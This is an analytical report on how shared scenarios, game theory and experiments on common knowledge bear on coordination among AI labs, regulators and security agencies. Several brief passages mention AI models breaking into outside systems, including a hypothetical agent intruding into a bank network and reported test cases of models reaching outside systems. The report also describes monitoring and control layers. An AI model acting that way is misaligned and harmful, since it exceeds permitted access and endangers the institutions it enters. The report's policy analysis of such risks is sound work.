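# Shared future scenarios as a way to coordinate AI labs, regulators and security agencies

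## What a shared scenario is, and what labs, regulators and security agencies must agree on

A shared scenario is a description of a possible future that several organisations write together or accept as a common basis for planning. The technique is older than modern AI. Prítyi, Docherty and Lavery (2022), in *Foresight and Anticipatory Governance in Practice*, a paper for the OECD, link it to pioneering work at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell and describe a Finnish government report on the future that has come out every four years since the 1990s. Under one proposal for advanced AI, the companies that build the strongest systems, the regulators and the security agencies would write or rehearse the same scenarios to agree in advance what the threats are and who does what about them.

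The proposal starts from the different knowledge and powers that AI labs, security agencies and regulators have. An AI lab, meaning a company that trains frontier models (the most capable of the day), knows how its own models behaved in training, what they do with their safeguards off, and what the next one can already do. It knows little about its rivals' models and even less about who is trying to steal its own. Security agencies know about the adversaries, largely from classified intelligence, but they cannot examine a lab's models unless the lab lets them. Regulators have the legal power to demand documents and impose fines, but much of what they know comes from the companies.

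Labs, regulators and security agencies each end up with their own threat picture, a view of which dangers are real, how likely and severe they are, and how to recognise them. Suppose a bank finds an intruder in its network, and the intruder turns out to be an AI agent running on a lab's computers. Engineers at the lab would look for a fault in a test setup, intelligence officers would ask which state was behind it, and a regulator would want to know whether the lab had reported it on time. Each reaction is reasonable, but the right response may depend on a fact that only one of the organisations has. Psychologists use the term "hidden profile" for group tasks like this, where the members can find the best answer only by pooling facts that each holds alone.

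### Who would have to agree, as of late 2026

In the United States, the labs' main contact in government is a small office at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced in June 2025 that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and focus more on AI's commercial potential, while still evaluating safety. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch, as the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* explains. The office is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

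The renaming gave the office no power to compel anyone. Under the mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its staff sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. They develop test methods with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and with the intelligence agencies. They also represent the US abroad against foreign regulation that the US considers burdensome, which is awkward to combine with planning alongside foreign regulators. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to write the office into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

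Five labs have testing agreements with CAISI. Those with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models. Labs often hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. A tester who meets only refusals learns little about what someone who stole the model could do with it.

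Specialists from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which the centre convenes. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists members including the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. TRAINS is probably the closest the US has to a place where labs and security agencies build a shared picture of threats. But its announced job is testing, which doesn't settle who would act on a bad result.

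The centre is poorly placed to lead anything larger. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), a wire story from November, gives its budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. It has had no permanent director since the last one resigned, and it has stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials will tone down its findings to please the industry, while others expect the closer relationship to bring money and attention. For joint planning, the loss of the published reports is the more immediate problem, because they gave every organisation the same facts to start from.

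On 4 October 2026 Trump set up a much more senior body, the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026) lists among its members Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds the vice president and the treasury secretary. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reports that Ferguson co-leads the Force with Clayton. The Force reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, and Trump said that it would consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious organisations. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*,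 writes that Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards.

The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government ministry and tests models by arrangement with the labs. It is not a regulator and cannot block a release or fine anyone. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a regulator. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents about a general-purpose model and evaluate the model, and the Commission can fine the company behind it. Developers of the riskiest models must also report serious incidents to the Office. But national security remains the responsibility of the EU's member states, so the Office has no intelligence service of its own.

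No single government has the full set of actors meant by "labs, regulators and security agencies". The US has most of the leading labs and the best intelligence on their adversaries, but no federal licensing of AI models. The EU has the legal powers but few of the labs. A scenario exercise would therefore have to be international to include every kind of knowledge and authority.

### Three barriers to planning together

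Trade secrets are the first obstacle, because labs guard most closely the facts that would make a scenario realistic: how near the next model is to a dangerous ability, how often the safeguards fail, and what the monitoring misses. Labs will share some of this with a government under contract. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, directs officials to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days of early access to certain models in return for confidentiality and intellectual-property protection. The scheme does not share this information with other labs, so a scenario that several labs write together will tend to feature an imaginary lab with imaginary weaknesses. Outsiders are in a worse position. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation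 Clearinghouse* (2026) complains that safety claims rest on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they choose.

Classification also blocks information from flowing the other way, from government to labs. Under the same order, the NSA's director uses a classified benchmarking process to decide which models have cyber abilities strong enough to make them "covered frontier models". A threshold like this is a natural trigger, meaning an observable event or threshold that organisations agree in advance will start or escalate a response. A lab can ask officials whether its model has crossed the line, and officials share their assessments "as appropriate". But a lab that cannot see the test cannot easily plan for a model it has yet to finish. The wider voluntary framework for testing, which the White House finalised in August, was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White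 House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Security clearances for a few lab employees would help, but those employees could not share what they learned with the colleagues who have to act on it.

Competition law is the barrier that has changed most in 2026. US antitrust law forbids rivals to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to hold back a product is a standard example. On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, which makes Grok) in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying users. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes their allegations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September urging the industry to cooperate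 on slowing down, and Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each publicly agreed the same day. The plaintiffs say this amounted to an illegal agreement that makes their subscriptions worth less. They also cite a July statement in which senior lab employees described competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow" development.

These are allegations, and a court may well decide that public statements of support do not add up to an agreement. Still, the limits of the complaint are useful to anyone designing a joint scenario. The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing among themselves to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down by itself. Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they also do not object to companies asking Congress or the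 White House for regulation. Amodei had anticipated this problem and wrote in the essay that the government should mediate talks between rivals "or at least enable" them.

Competition law should mostly affect agreements about what to do, such as a rule that every lab will stop training when a certain test comes out badly. Such a rule limits output and, unless a government imposes it, closely resembles what the plaintiffs are suing over. Both kinds of secrecy mostly affect agreements about what the danger is, such as a scenario in which spies steal a model, which limits nobody's output. There is some overlap, since labs that exchange release dates to make a scenario realistic would also worry their lawyers. Ferguson's seat on the Force may reassure companies somewhat, but private citizens brought this case, and they do not need the Federal Trade Commission's permission to bring another.

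### How people make a scenario set

Planners usually write a scenario set, meaning several contrasting scenarios that they use side by side, with none presented as the forecast. Prítyi and colleagues describe the broader practice, strategic foresight, as scanning for signs of change, developing several possible futures and working out what each implies for present policy. A group would go through something like the following, using an invented case about the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which are all a thief needs to run it).

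1. **The question.** The group picks a decision and a period. "What should we do if a frontier model's weights leave a lab's control in the next three years?" is workable. "What is the future of AI?" gives nobody anything to decide.
2. **The uncertainties.** Members list what could shape the answer, set aside what they regard as nearly certain, and keep the two or so unknowns that matter most. Here these might be who ends up with the weights, a state that keeps them secret or a gang that posts them online, and whether the lab notices within days or months.
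3. **The stories.** Two uncertainties with two values each give four combinations, and the group drops any that make no sense. In one story an intelligence agency learns of the theft months before the lab does. In another the weights are on the internet by evening and everyone knows.
4. **The implications.** The group runs its existing plans through each story. If the agency finds out first, does anyone at the lab have the clearance to take the call? If the weights are public, nobody can recall the copies, so the work passes to the banks and hospitals that must fix their software. A measure that helps in every story is the easiest to agree on.
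5. **The warning signs.** For each story members write down what they would see early on if it were the one coming true. When they attach an action and a responsible person to a sign, it becomes a trigger.

Groups tend to hesitate at the third step. Prítyi and colleagues stress the need for uncomfortable scenarios, which expose hidden assumptions, and argue that foresight teams need some independence from the people in power to write them. They also report that Finnish ministries see the future differently because their sectors do, and use joint work to articulate these tensions and build a shared understanding of them. This is only modestly encouraging for AI, because the claim rests on an interview with one Finnish foresight expert, and groups can understand a disagreement without resolving it.

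Forecasts, reasonable worst-case scenarios and exercise scripts can look similar to scenario sets. A forecast gives a probability, such as a 10 per cent chance that AI model weights will be stolen by 2029, and forecasts can later be scored against what happened, at least when there are many of them. Scenario sets are harder to evaluate because they have no probabilities attached, though Estonia's parliamentary Foresight Centre does compare its old scenarios with what happened. A reasonable worst-case scenario is the severe but plausible version of a risk that a government chooses as its basis for planning, as the UK does in its national risk assessments. Governments use it to work out how many staff and how much equipment a response would need. An exercise script is a timeline of fictional events for a tabletop exercise, in which participants play roles and talk through their response to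 a crisis. Its writers choose events that will force decisions, whether or not they are likely, and the organisers afterwards write an after-action report on what the exercise showed and what should change.

Organisations can share any of these, and can easily start using one as if it were another. For example, a planner picks the most vivid story from a set, or the worst case, and a year later the department is treating it as a prediction.

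### Two things to agree on

When people say that a scenario "got everyone on the same page", they may mean that the lab, the regulator and the agency agree on the threat picture, or that they agree on response roles. If they agree on the threat picture, each would separately name roughly the same dangers, rank them in a similar order and expect the same early signs. A response role is what an organisation is expected and authorised to do in a crisis. If they agree on response roles, each would separately give the same answer when asked, for example, who can order a model offline.

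When dividing up roles, each organization must also know what the others expect of it. A lab that leaves it to the NSA to warn the banks has to be sure that the NSA sees this as its job and knows the lab is relying on it. The ideal is common knowledge, in which everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on without limit. Without it, people in a hurry fall back on a focal point, an option they converge on without communicating because it stands out to all of them. That might be the one official everybody has met, who may have no authority.

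Labs and governments can agree on a danger without agreeing on who should respond to it. On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary two-page document. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the accord to recent disclosures that models had reached outside systems during tests. The signatories agreed on the danger that models might hack or enter systems in ways nobody intended. They also agreed on four layers of control, all arranged by the company: internal monitoring, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. These controls don't settle whom a lab should call when its model is inside a hospital's network, or which agency would then take charge.

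### Three ways for agreement to be false

False consensus here means apparent agreement that is mistaken, hides differences in meaning, or leaves out people whose agreement is needed. It differs from what psychologists call the "false consensus effect", a person's tendency to overestimate how many others share their opinions.

In the simplest case, everyone agrees on the wrong scenario. The organisations mean the same thing, trust each other and prepare together for a future that does not arrive. This can leave them worse off than if they had kept arguing, because nobody is still looking for alternatives. Groupthink, Irving Janis's term for a cohesive group suppressing doubt to keep its agreement, can cause this. Secrecy can too, because if only a dozen people are cleared to see the evidence behind a scenario, nobody else can notice that it is weak.

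Organisations can also agree on words that mean different things to them. The US executive branch recently made "super intelligence" its official term for AI, whereas researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a system far beyond human ability in almost every field. A federal official would read a joint protocol for "a super intelligence emergency" as covering a chatbot that leaks medical records, while a lab researcher might think it was about losing control of something cleverer than its makers. Both could sign it in good faith. Organisations can catch such misunderstandings by separately writing down what they would do in the same concrete event.

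The remaining form is agreement that leaves out people who matter. Microsoft has a testing agreement with the US centre but is not among the six companies in the accord. No Chinese developer signed either, although CAISI considered GLM-5.2, whose weights the Chinese company Z.ai released openly in June 2026, worth assessing. Even if the signatories understood each other perfectly, they would have no promise from a company that can release a comparable model next month, and no arrangement with the European officials who can fine them for how they handle an incident.

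## What models of coordination predict

Economists and sociologists have simple models of people who would do better by acting together. In some of these models a shared scenario is very useful, and in others it is useless or even harmful. Much depends on why the parties aren't already acting together. Sometimes each would cooperate if it could count on the other. In other cases one party gains by not cooperating when the other does, and a vivid description of the danger doesn't reduce that temptation.

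### An assurance game between a lab and an agency

Suppose a lab and a security agency each choose between a joint plan and a plan of their own. Under the joint plan, the lab phones the agency within an hour of finding its model in an outside system, and the agency keeps a duty team ready to act on the call. Under their own plans, the lab leaves the matter to its engineers and lawyers, and the agency relies on its own intelligence.

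Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can catch rabbits alone. The payoffs below come from the stag hunt in *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996), a survey of what costless communication can achieve. The lab's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Agency follows the joint plan | Agency follows its own plan |
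|---|---|---|
| **Lab follows the joint plan** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Lab follows its own plan** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

A lab gets a payoff of zero if it pays for on-call staff and admits an embarrassing fault, but nobody at the agency can do anything about it. A party gets 8 if it keeps to its own plan while the other commits, because it benefits somewhat from the other's effort.

If each party expects the other to follow the joint plan, neither wants to switch, because following it yields 9 and switching yields 8. The same is true if each expects the other to go its own way, because doing likewise yields 7 and following the plan alone yields 0. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither party can gain by changing its choice alone.

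Let p be the probability the lab assigns to the agency following the joint plan. The joint plan is then worth 9p to the lab on average, and its own plan is worth 8p + 7(1 − p), or 7 + p. The joint plan is better only if p is above 7/8, or 87.5 per cent. So a lab that is 80 per cent sure the agency will follow the joint plan will still choose its own, even if the two agree completely about the danger and the best response to it.

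### How a public scenario can supply the missing belief

The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea of a focal point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Myerson writes in *Focal coordination and language in human evolution* that anything that draws the players' attention to one equilibrium may lead them to expect it, and so to act on it. A scenario in which the lab phones at two in the morning and a named duty officer picks up could make the joint plan a focal point. The scenario doesn't have to be likely, or even very good, to have this effect.

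Farrell and Rabin find the emphasis on coordinating without communication surprising, since people with a small coordination problem can usually just talk. They add that ready-made focal points tend to fit badly. Schelling's best-known example, Grand Central Station as the place where two people might look for each other in New York, may suit neither of them. But in an AI emergency, the people involved may be strangers with only an hour to coordinate and lawyers limiting what they can tell each other. Writing a scenario beforehand lets them talk while there is still time to choose a focal point that fits.

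How the scenario reaches people also matters. *Rational Ritual* (Chwe, 2001) gives the example of two colleagues standing apart on a crowded bus when a friend on the pavement shouts an invitation to both. Both hear it and want to go, but each will get off only if the other does. One sees the other look up at the shout, but the other may not have spotted the first in the crowd and so may stay on. The first therefore stays on too.

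If someone emails a scenario to six organisations, every recipient has the document, but none can tell whether the others read it or took it seriously. Chwe explains public ceremonies as a way to let members of an audience know what the others know. He thinks people often sit in inward-facing circles for the same reason, because everyone can see that the others are paying attention. On this view, a lab's head of security and an agency's duty officer gain more from one session in the same room than from a year of circulated drafts. They also need a common vocabulary, since each has to know how the other understood the message.

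Chwe also argues that networks in which a person's friends know each other spread news slowly but are good at producing common knowledge. The US testing agreements form the opposite kind of network, because each lab has a separate agreement with the government's testing centre. The centre can learn something from every lab, but one lab doesn't find out what another has promised to do in an emergency.

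Even a public promise has a weakness, as the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out. If the agency believes the lab's promise to follow the joint plan, the lab has a reason to keep it, so Farrell and Rabin call the promise self-committing. But a lab that secretly means to go its own way would make the same promise, because it gets 8 if the agency commits and only 7 if it doesn't. The promise is therefore not self-signalling, a term for a message that the speaker would want to send only if it were true. Aumann concluded that talk has no effect in this game, whereas Farrell and Rabin suspect that it has a considerable effect.

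Planners have some control over the payoffs. Suppose the agency's duty team is useful only to a lab that shares its logs, so a lab that goes its own way while the agency commits gets 6 instead of 8. A lab that planned to go its own way would then prefer the agency not to commit, which makes a promise to commit self-signalling. To commit itself, the lab also needs less confidence that the agency will commit, 7/10 instead of 7/8.

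### When one party gains by letting the other down

Two rival labs, each deciding whether to disclose dangerous failures in its models, could face a prisoner's dilemma. In an example that again uses Farrell and Rabin's numbers, each lab gets 7 if both disclose and 6 if both keep quiet. If only one discloses, it gets 5 because it frightens its customers, while its silent rival learns from the disclosure and gets 8. Each lab gets more by keeping quiet whatever the other does, so both keep quiet and get 6, although both would get 7 if they disclosed.

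A shared scenario cannot move the labs to a different equilibrium here, because this game has only one. The assurance game has two, and a scenario can move people from one to the other. In this game, the labs could write a scenario together about one of them hiding a failure, agree on every detail, and still have the same incentives as before.

A change in the payoffs or a binding commitment would help. If a regulator fines silent labs 2 points, a lab whose rival discloses gets 6 by keeping quiet and 7 by disclosing. A lab whose rival keeps quiet gets 4 by doing the same and 5 by disclosing. Disclosure is then the better choice in both cases. A scenario might help a legislature see why it should introduce the fine, but it would then influence the labs only indirectly, through the fine.

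Repeated dealings can also make cooperation an equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin describe two firms that restrict output together, each threatening to go back to full competition if the other cheats. This is an equilibrium if both care enough about future profits, so talk could help them reach it. They note that this is much of the reason antitrust law disapproves of competitors talking about prices. Labs that promised each other to slow down would be in a similar position, and the subscribers suing them allege roughly that.

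Response roles often involve a milder conflict. Two agencies may both prefer a single leader to unclear leadership, while each wants to be the leader. Game theorists call this the battle of the sexes. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, found that talk achieves only partial coordination in games like this, even if the conflict is small. If both agencies announce that they are in charge, the announcements don't settle who leads. Someone with authority over both has to pick the leader first, and then a scenario is a good way to make sure everybody knows.

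### Why reports between wary parties stay vague

Economists call communication "cheap talk" when it costs nothing, binds nobody and cannot be checked. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model, in which a better-informed sender reports to a receiver whose action affects them both.

Suppose a lab knows how dangerous its model is on a scale from 0 to 1. The agency considers every value equally likely and wants its response to match the true value. The lab wants a response 0.1 lower, because a heavier response costs it money. If the agency believed exact figures, a lab whose model is at 0.7 would report 0.6. The agency would learn to add 0.1, the lab would lower its figure further, and soon the agency could learn nothing from the figures.

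Two words can still work. Suppose the agency takes "low" to mean anything from 0 to 0.7 and responds at the midpoint, 0.35, and takes "high" to mean 0.7 to 1 and responds at 0.85. A lab at exactly 0.7 wants 0.6, which is equally far from both responses. Labs below 0.7 prefer the response to "low" and labs above it prefer the response to "high", so no lab has a reason to lie. With this much conflict a third word would not work, and if the gap between what the two sides want reached 0.25, even two words would fail. Crawford and Sobel proved in general that the sender reports only which band the truth falls in, and that closer interests allow finer bands.

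When a jointly written scenario contains a vague phrase like "a serious loss of control", the phrase may be as much as the labs can credibly tell an agency whose response they fear, rather than a result of bad drafting. In that case, pressing them for probabilities would yield numbers but no more information.

Checking a lab's claims is a better remedy. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with a family of models, begun by Grossman and by Milgrom in 1981, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. A government tester who runs a lab's AI model is close to that situation. The lab can refuse to hand over the AI model, but refusing gives the tester a reason to be suspicious.

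### When people lean too hard on a shared scenario

More common knowledge is better in the assurance game, but it can do harm in the model Morris and Shin (2002) built in *Social Value of Public Information*. They had financial markets and central banks in mind, but their model also applies when many officials and engineers each decide how much to prepare for some danger.

Call the right amount of preparation θ (theta). Nobody knows it, but everyone has two clues:

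- **The public signal, y.** This is θ plus a random error, and everyone sees it and knows that the others do. Here it is the shared scenario. Its precision is α (alpha), which is 1 divided by the variance of the error, so a vague scenario has a low α.
- **A private signal, x.** This is θ plus an error that differs from person to person, such as what an engineer has seen in a lab's own tests. Its precision is β (beta).

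Each person wants their choice to be close to both the true value θ and everyone else's choices. The weight on matching others is r, between 0 and 1, and the weight on matching θ is 1 − r. Their best choice is therefore (1 − r) times their estimate of θ plus r times their estimate of the average choice.

Someone who cared only about being right would weight the clues by their precision, and give the scenario α/(α + β). To see what matching does, suppose that everyone else puts weight w on the scenario. A person's best guess at the average choice is then w times y plus (1 − w) times their own estimate of θ. When this goes into the rule above, the weight they put on their private signal comes to (1 − rw)β/(α + β). In equilibrium they do what the others do, so this must equal 1 − w. Solving for w gives the weight on the scenario:

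w = α / (α + β(1 − r))

This is always larger than α/(α + β) if r is above zero and the scenario has any precision at all. A private clue says something about the danger but little about what other people will do, while the scenario is informative about both. Morris and Shin measure the damage by the average squared distance between people's choices and θ. The matching part drops out, because in their model one person's gain from being close to the crowd is another's loss. The expected loss is:

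(α + β(1 − r)²) / (α + β(1 − r))²

Take r = 0.75 and β = 10, so that people care a good deal about matching and have fairly good private information.

| Precision of the scenario (α) | Weight people give it | Weight it deserves | Expected loss | Loss if they gave it the weight it deserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no scenario) | 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.133 | 0.091 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.100 | 0.067 |
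| 10 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.068 | 0.050 |

The vague scenario, at α = 1, leaves people worse off than no scenario. It contains some information, and people would do slightly better than without it if they gave it a weight of 0.09. But they give it about three times that weight, which is rational for each of them because they expect the others to do the same. People do as well as they would with no scenario when α reaches 5, and better above that.

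Morris and Shin add that people who rely less on private information have less reason to gather it. An agency that plans around the shared scenario may collect less of the information that could show the scenario is wrong.

### How often would that happen?

Svensson's *Social Value of Public Information* (2006) accepted the mathematics and argued that it supports openness. A small improvement in the public signal does harm only if α/β is below (2r − 1)(1 − r), which peaks at 1/8 when r = 0.75. Harm therefore requires that the public signal be at least eight times as noisy as the private ones, and that people care more about matching than about being right. A public signal is also better than none once α exceeds β(2r − 1), which is 5 in the example and always less than β. Central banks spend far more on data than any trader does, so Svensson thought the harmful case very unlikely.

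Morris, Shin and Tong accepted these conclusions in *Social Value of Public Information*, a reply in the same journal. But they pointed out that when r is close to 1, a public signal must be almost as precise as the private ones to be better than no public signal. At r = 0.95, it needs 90 per cent of their precision.

They also dropped the assumption that everyone's errors are independent, which fails when a flawed conventional wisdom has taken hold. In their example, two people's private signals share a common error, and a central bank can make its announcement more accurate by using a source that contains the same error. If it does, and the shared error is as large as the error in the bank's clean source, the expected loss is 0.389. If it discards that source and publishes a noisier estimate, the loss is 0.347. The loss would be 0.5 with no announcement, so both announcements help, but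 the more accurate one helps less.

Which case does AI resemble? The answer probably differs between the two kinds of agreement.

Matching plans has real value for response roles. If a lab shuts a model down while an agency needs it running to trace whoever is controlling it, both plans fail. Morris and Shin's model omits that value, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that papers that include it reach different conclusions. The assurance game fits response roles better, and even a crude scenario may be worth having.

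When organisations assess threats, accuracy matters much more than agreement, and much of the incentive to agree is probably that it is safer to be wrong when everyone else is too. The precision of private information also varies a lot by subject. An engineer may know far more about how one lab's safeguards fail than any scenario about an imaginary lab can convey, and the gap in precision could well exceed Svensson's factor of eight. The same engineer knows almost nothing about foreign spies, so even a rough scenario would help there. Labs also hire from each other and read the same forecasts, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

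This gives planners a reason to use a set of scenarios when working out what the danger is, because people then have no single story to converge on. For settling who phones whom, one story that everybody knows is better.

### Working together without agreeing on the meaning

All these models assume that people who see the same signal read it the same way, but sociologists have studied what happens when they don't. *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) examines the early decades of a zoology museum at Berkeley. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence for theories about evolution and the environment. He depended on amateur collectors who liked camping, trappers who wanted money, a patron who wanted to preserve a record of Californian wildlife, and university administrators. Many of them shared the broad goal of preserving California's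 nature. The work went well without requiring them to agree with Grinnell about the science.

Star and Griesemer explain this partly by what they call boundary objects, which are flexible enough for each group to adapt to its own needs but stable enough for all to recognise. California was one. The collectors' maps showed trails and campsites and the biologists' maps showed ecological zones, but both used the same state outline. Another was the standard form that collectors filled in for each animal. It covered how to record a specimen but not why anyone wanted it, so a collector needed no opinion about evolution to complete it properly.

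A shared scenario or an incident report form can help groups coordinate even if they use it for different purposes. A lab's engineers might want to know when a model first reached an outside system so they can find the fault, while a regulator might want the same information to decide whether the lab reported late. They do not need to agree on what the incident meant, as long as they record the time in the same way.

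The museum's contributors worked separately, and Grinnell could sort out the meaning of a specimen months later. In an emergency, a lab and an agency that have both agreed to "contain the model" cannot wait that long to discover that one meant cutting its internet access and the other meant deleting it. The loose wording that let both agree would then cause the problem. Star later complained that readers had focused on this looseness and neglected the rest of the idea, including the working arrangements around the object and the movement between its vague shared form and its precise local ones.

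Kimble, Grenier and Goglio-Primard (2010) criticise the usual account of boundary objects for ignoring politics between groups, according to doc.surf's reference article *boundary object*. A scenario that a government drafts and labs accept may reflect who had more power, and the labs may keep their private doubts. Separate written answers from each organisation can reveal these doubts as well as ambiguous wording. If the answers are compatible, differences over meaning may be harmless. But if two organisations would both begin by taking control of the same servers, they need to settle that conflict before anyone uses the scenario as a plan.

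## Laboratory experiments on common knowledge, group discussion and scenarios

In the assurance game, a lab follows the joint plan only if it is confident enough that the agency will too. The model specifies how much confidence is needed but not where it would come from, and real people may not reason like the players in it. Psychologists and economists have studied how volunteers behave in games and group discussions of this kind, and have tested whether scenarios improve people's estimates. Most of the volunteers were students or paid online participants, and few had ever been accountable to a minister or a board.

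### Telling each person, or telling everyone at once

Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker published the experiments closest to the assurance game in 2014. They ran four of them on 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. Participants played butchers and bakers. As Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* explains, a baker could make dinner rolls for a small profit, or hot dog buns for a larger one that depended on the butcher making hot dogs. The butcher would do that only if the price was high enough. The researchers varied how news of the price got around:

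- **Private knowledge.** A messenger told the baker the price, and the baker had no idea what the butcher knew.
- **Shared knowledge.** The messenger told both of them. In one version the baker knew that the butcher knew, but the butcher was unaware that the baker did. In a deeper version the butcher also knew that the baker knew, and the chain stopped there.
- **Common knowledge.** A loudspeaker announced the price to the whole market.

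In the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), Thomas says that about 15 per cent of people tried to work together when they had private knowledge, 50 per cent when they had shared knowledge and 85 per cent when they had common knowledge. In a later talk, Pinker put the figures at about 10, just under 50 and about 90 per cent.

An emailed scenario is like the messenger, and a joint session is more like the loudspeaker. But even 85 per cent might not be enough, since the lab in the last section had to be 87.5 per cent sure of the agency, or 70 per cent after planners changed the payoffs. The comparison is rough because the market game had different payoffs, but it suggests that planners may need to both hold a joint session and change the payoffs.

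A loudspeaker might coordinate people without any of them thinking about what the others think, much as the full moon coordinates corals' release of eggs and sperm. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, tested whether people do reason about what others know. They gave 60 people short stories, such as one in which two neighbours, Edward and Sally, see a car crash together. Participants rated how sure they were that Edward held beliefs like "Sally knows I'm aware of the car crash", then rated longer chains of such beliefs. When the characters had seen the event together, average certainty was 88 per cent for the event itself and 73 per cent for a chain six levels deep.

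Some people made the inference when they shouldn't have. The researchers showed participants a chain of 18 levels, too long for anyone to follow, and asked whether Edward would be justified in believing it. After a public event, 63 per cent said yes. When only one of the two characters knew that the other knew, 23 per cent still said yes, although the right answer was no. In a second study, with cartoon videos and 57 people, the figures were 90 per cent for a public event and 18 per cent for a private one. Even two of the three researchers made a version of this mistake while designing the second study, and their colleague caught it.

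### Mistaking shared knowledge for common knowledge

*The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) uses a game in which this mistake costs players money. Two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, and each knows only their own arrival time. If both arrive before 9:00, they do best by meeting in the canteen. Anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later must go to their office. If one goes to the canteen and the other to the office, both pay a heavy penalty.

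Someone who arrives at 8:50 should worry, because the colleague may arrive at 9:00. Someone who arrives at 8:30 knows the colleague will come by 8:40, but a colleague who arrives at 8:40 has to consider that the first person may have arrived at 8:50 and gone to the office for fear of a 9:00 arrival. The same reasoning applies to every earlier arrival time. Two players are certain to match only if both always go to the office.

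Bolander and colleagues recruited 680 online workers in 2019 and gave each $10, which they could lose over up to ten rounds. Two players who always chose the office could have kept $9.80 each. On average people kept $2.36, and only 46 of the 340 pairs finished all ten rounds with any money left. Players typically chose the canteen if they arrived before about 8:50 and the office if they arrived later, and those who arrived at 8:30 or earlier were very confident of meeting their colleague. The 122 students in two classes at a Danish technical university, who played for no money, did somewhat better but showed the same pattern. One class was studying systems of several interacting agents, so its students had more reason than most to see the problem.

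These results seem to conflict with those of Thomas and colleagues, whose players clearly treated shared and common knowledge differently. Bolander and colleagues explain that earlier experimenters told players who knew what, whereas their own players had to work it out, as people in organisations do.

The problem in the canteen game can also arise with triggers. Suppose a lab and an agency agree to start a joint response when an incident reaches level 9 on a severity scale. Each rates the incident from its own evidence, and their ratings often differ by one level. Sooner or later the lab will rate an incident 9 and start, while the agency rates it 8 and waits. Lowering the threshold only moves the disagreement to a different level. It would be better for one party to rate the incident and announce the rating to everybody at once, even if that rating is slightly less accurate than two separate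 ones.

### When each side prefers a different plan

The players in these games all want the same outcome, but labs and agencies often don't. If both want to lead the response, they are in the battle of the sexes game from the last section. A shared scenario that names a leader is supposed to help by giving them a focal point.

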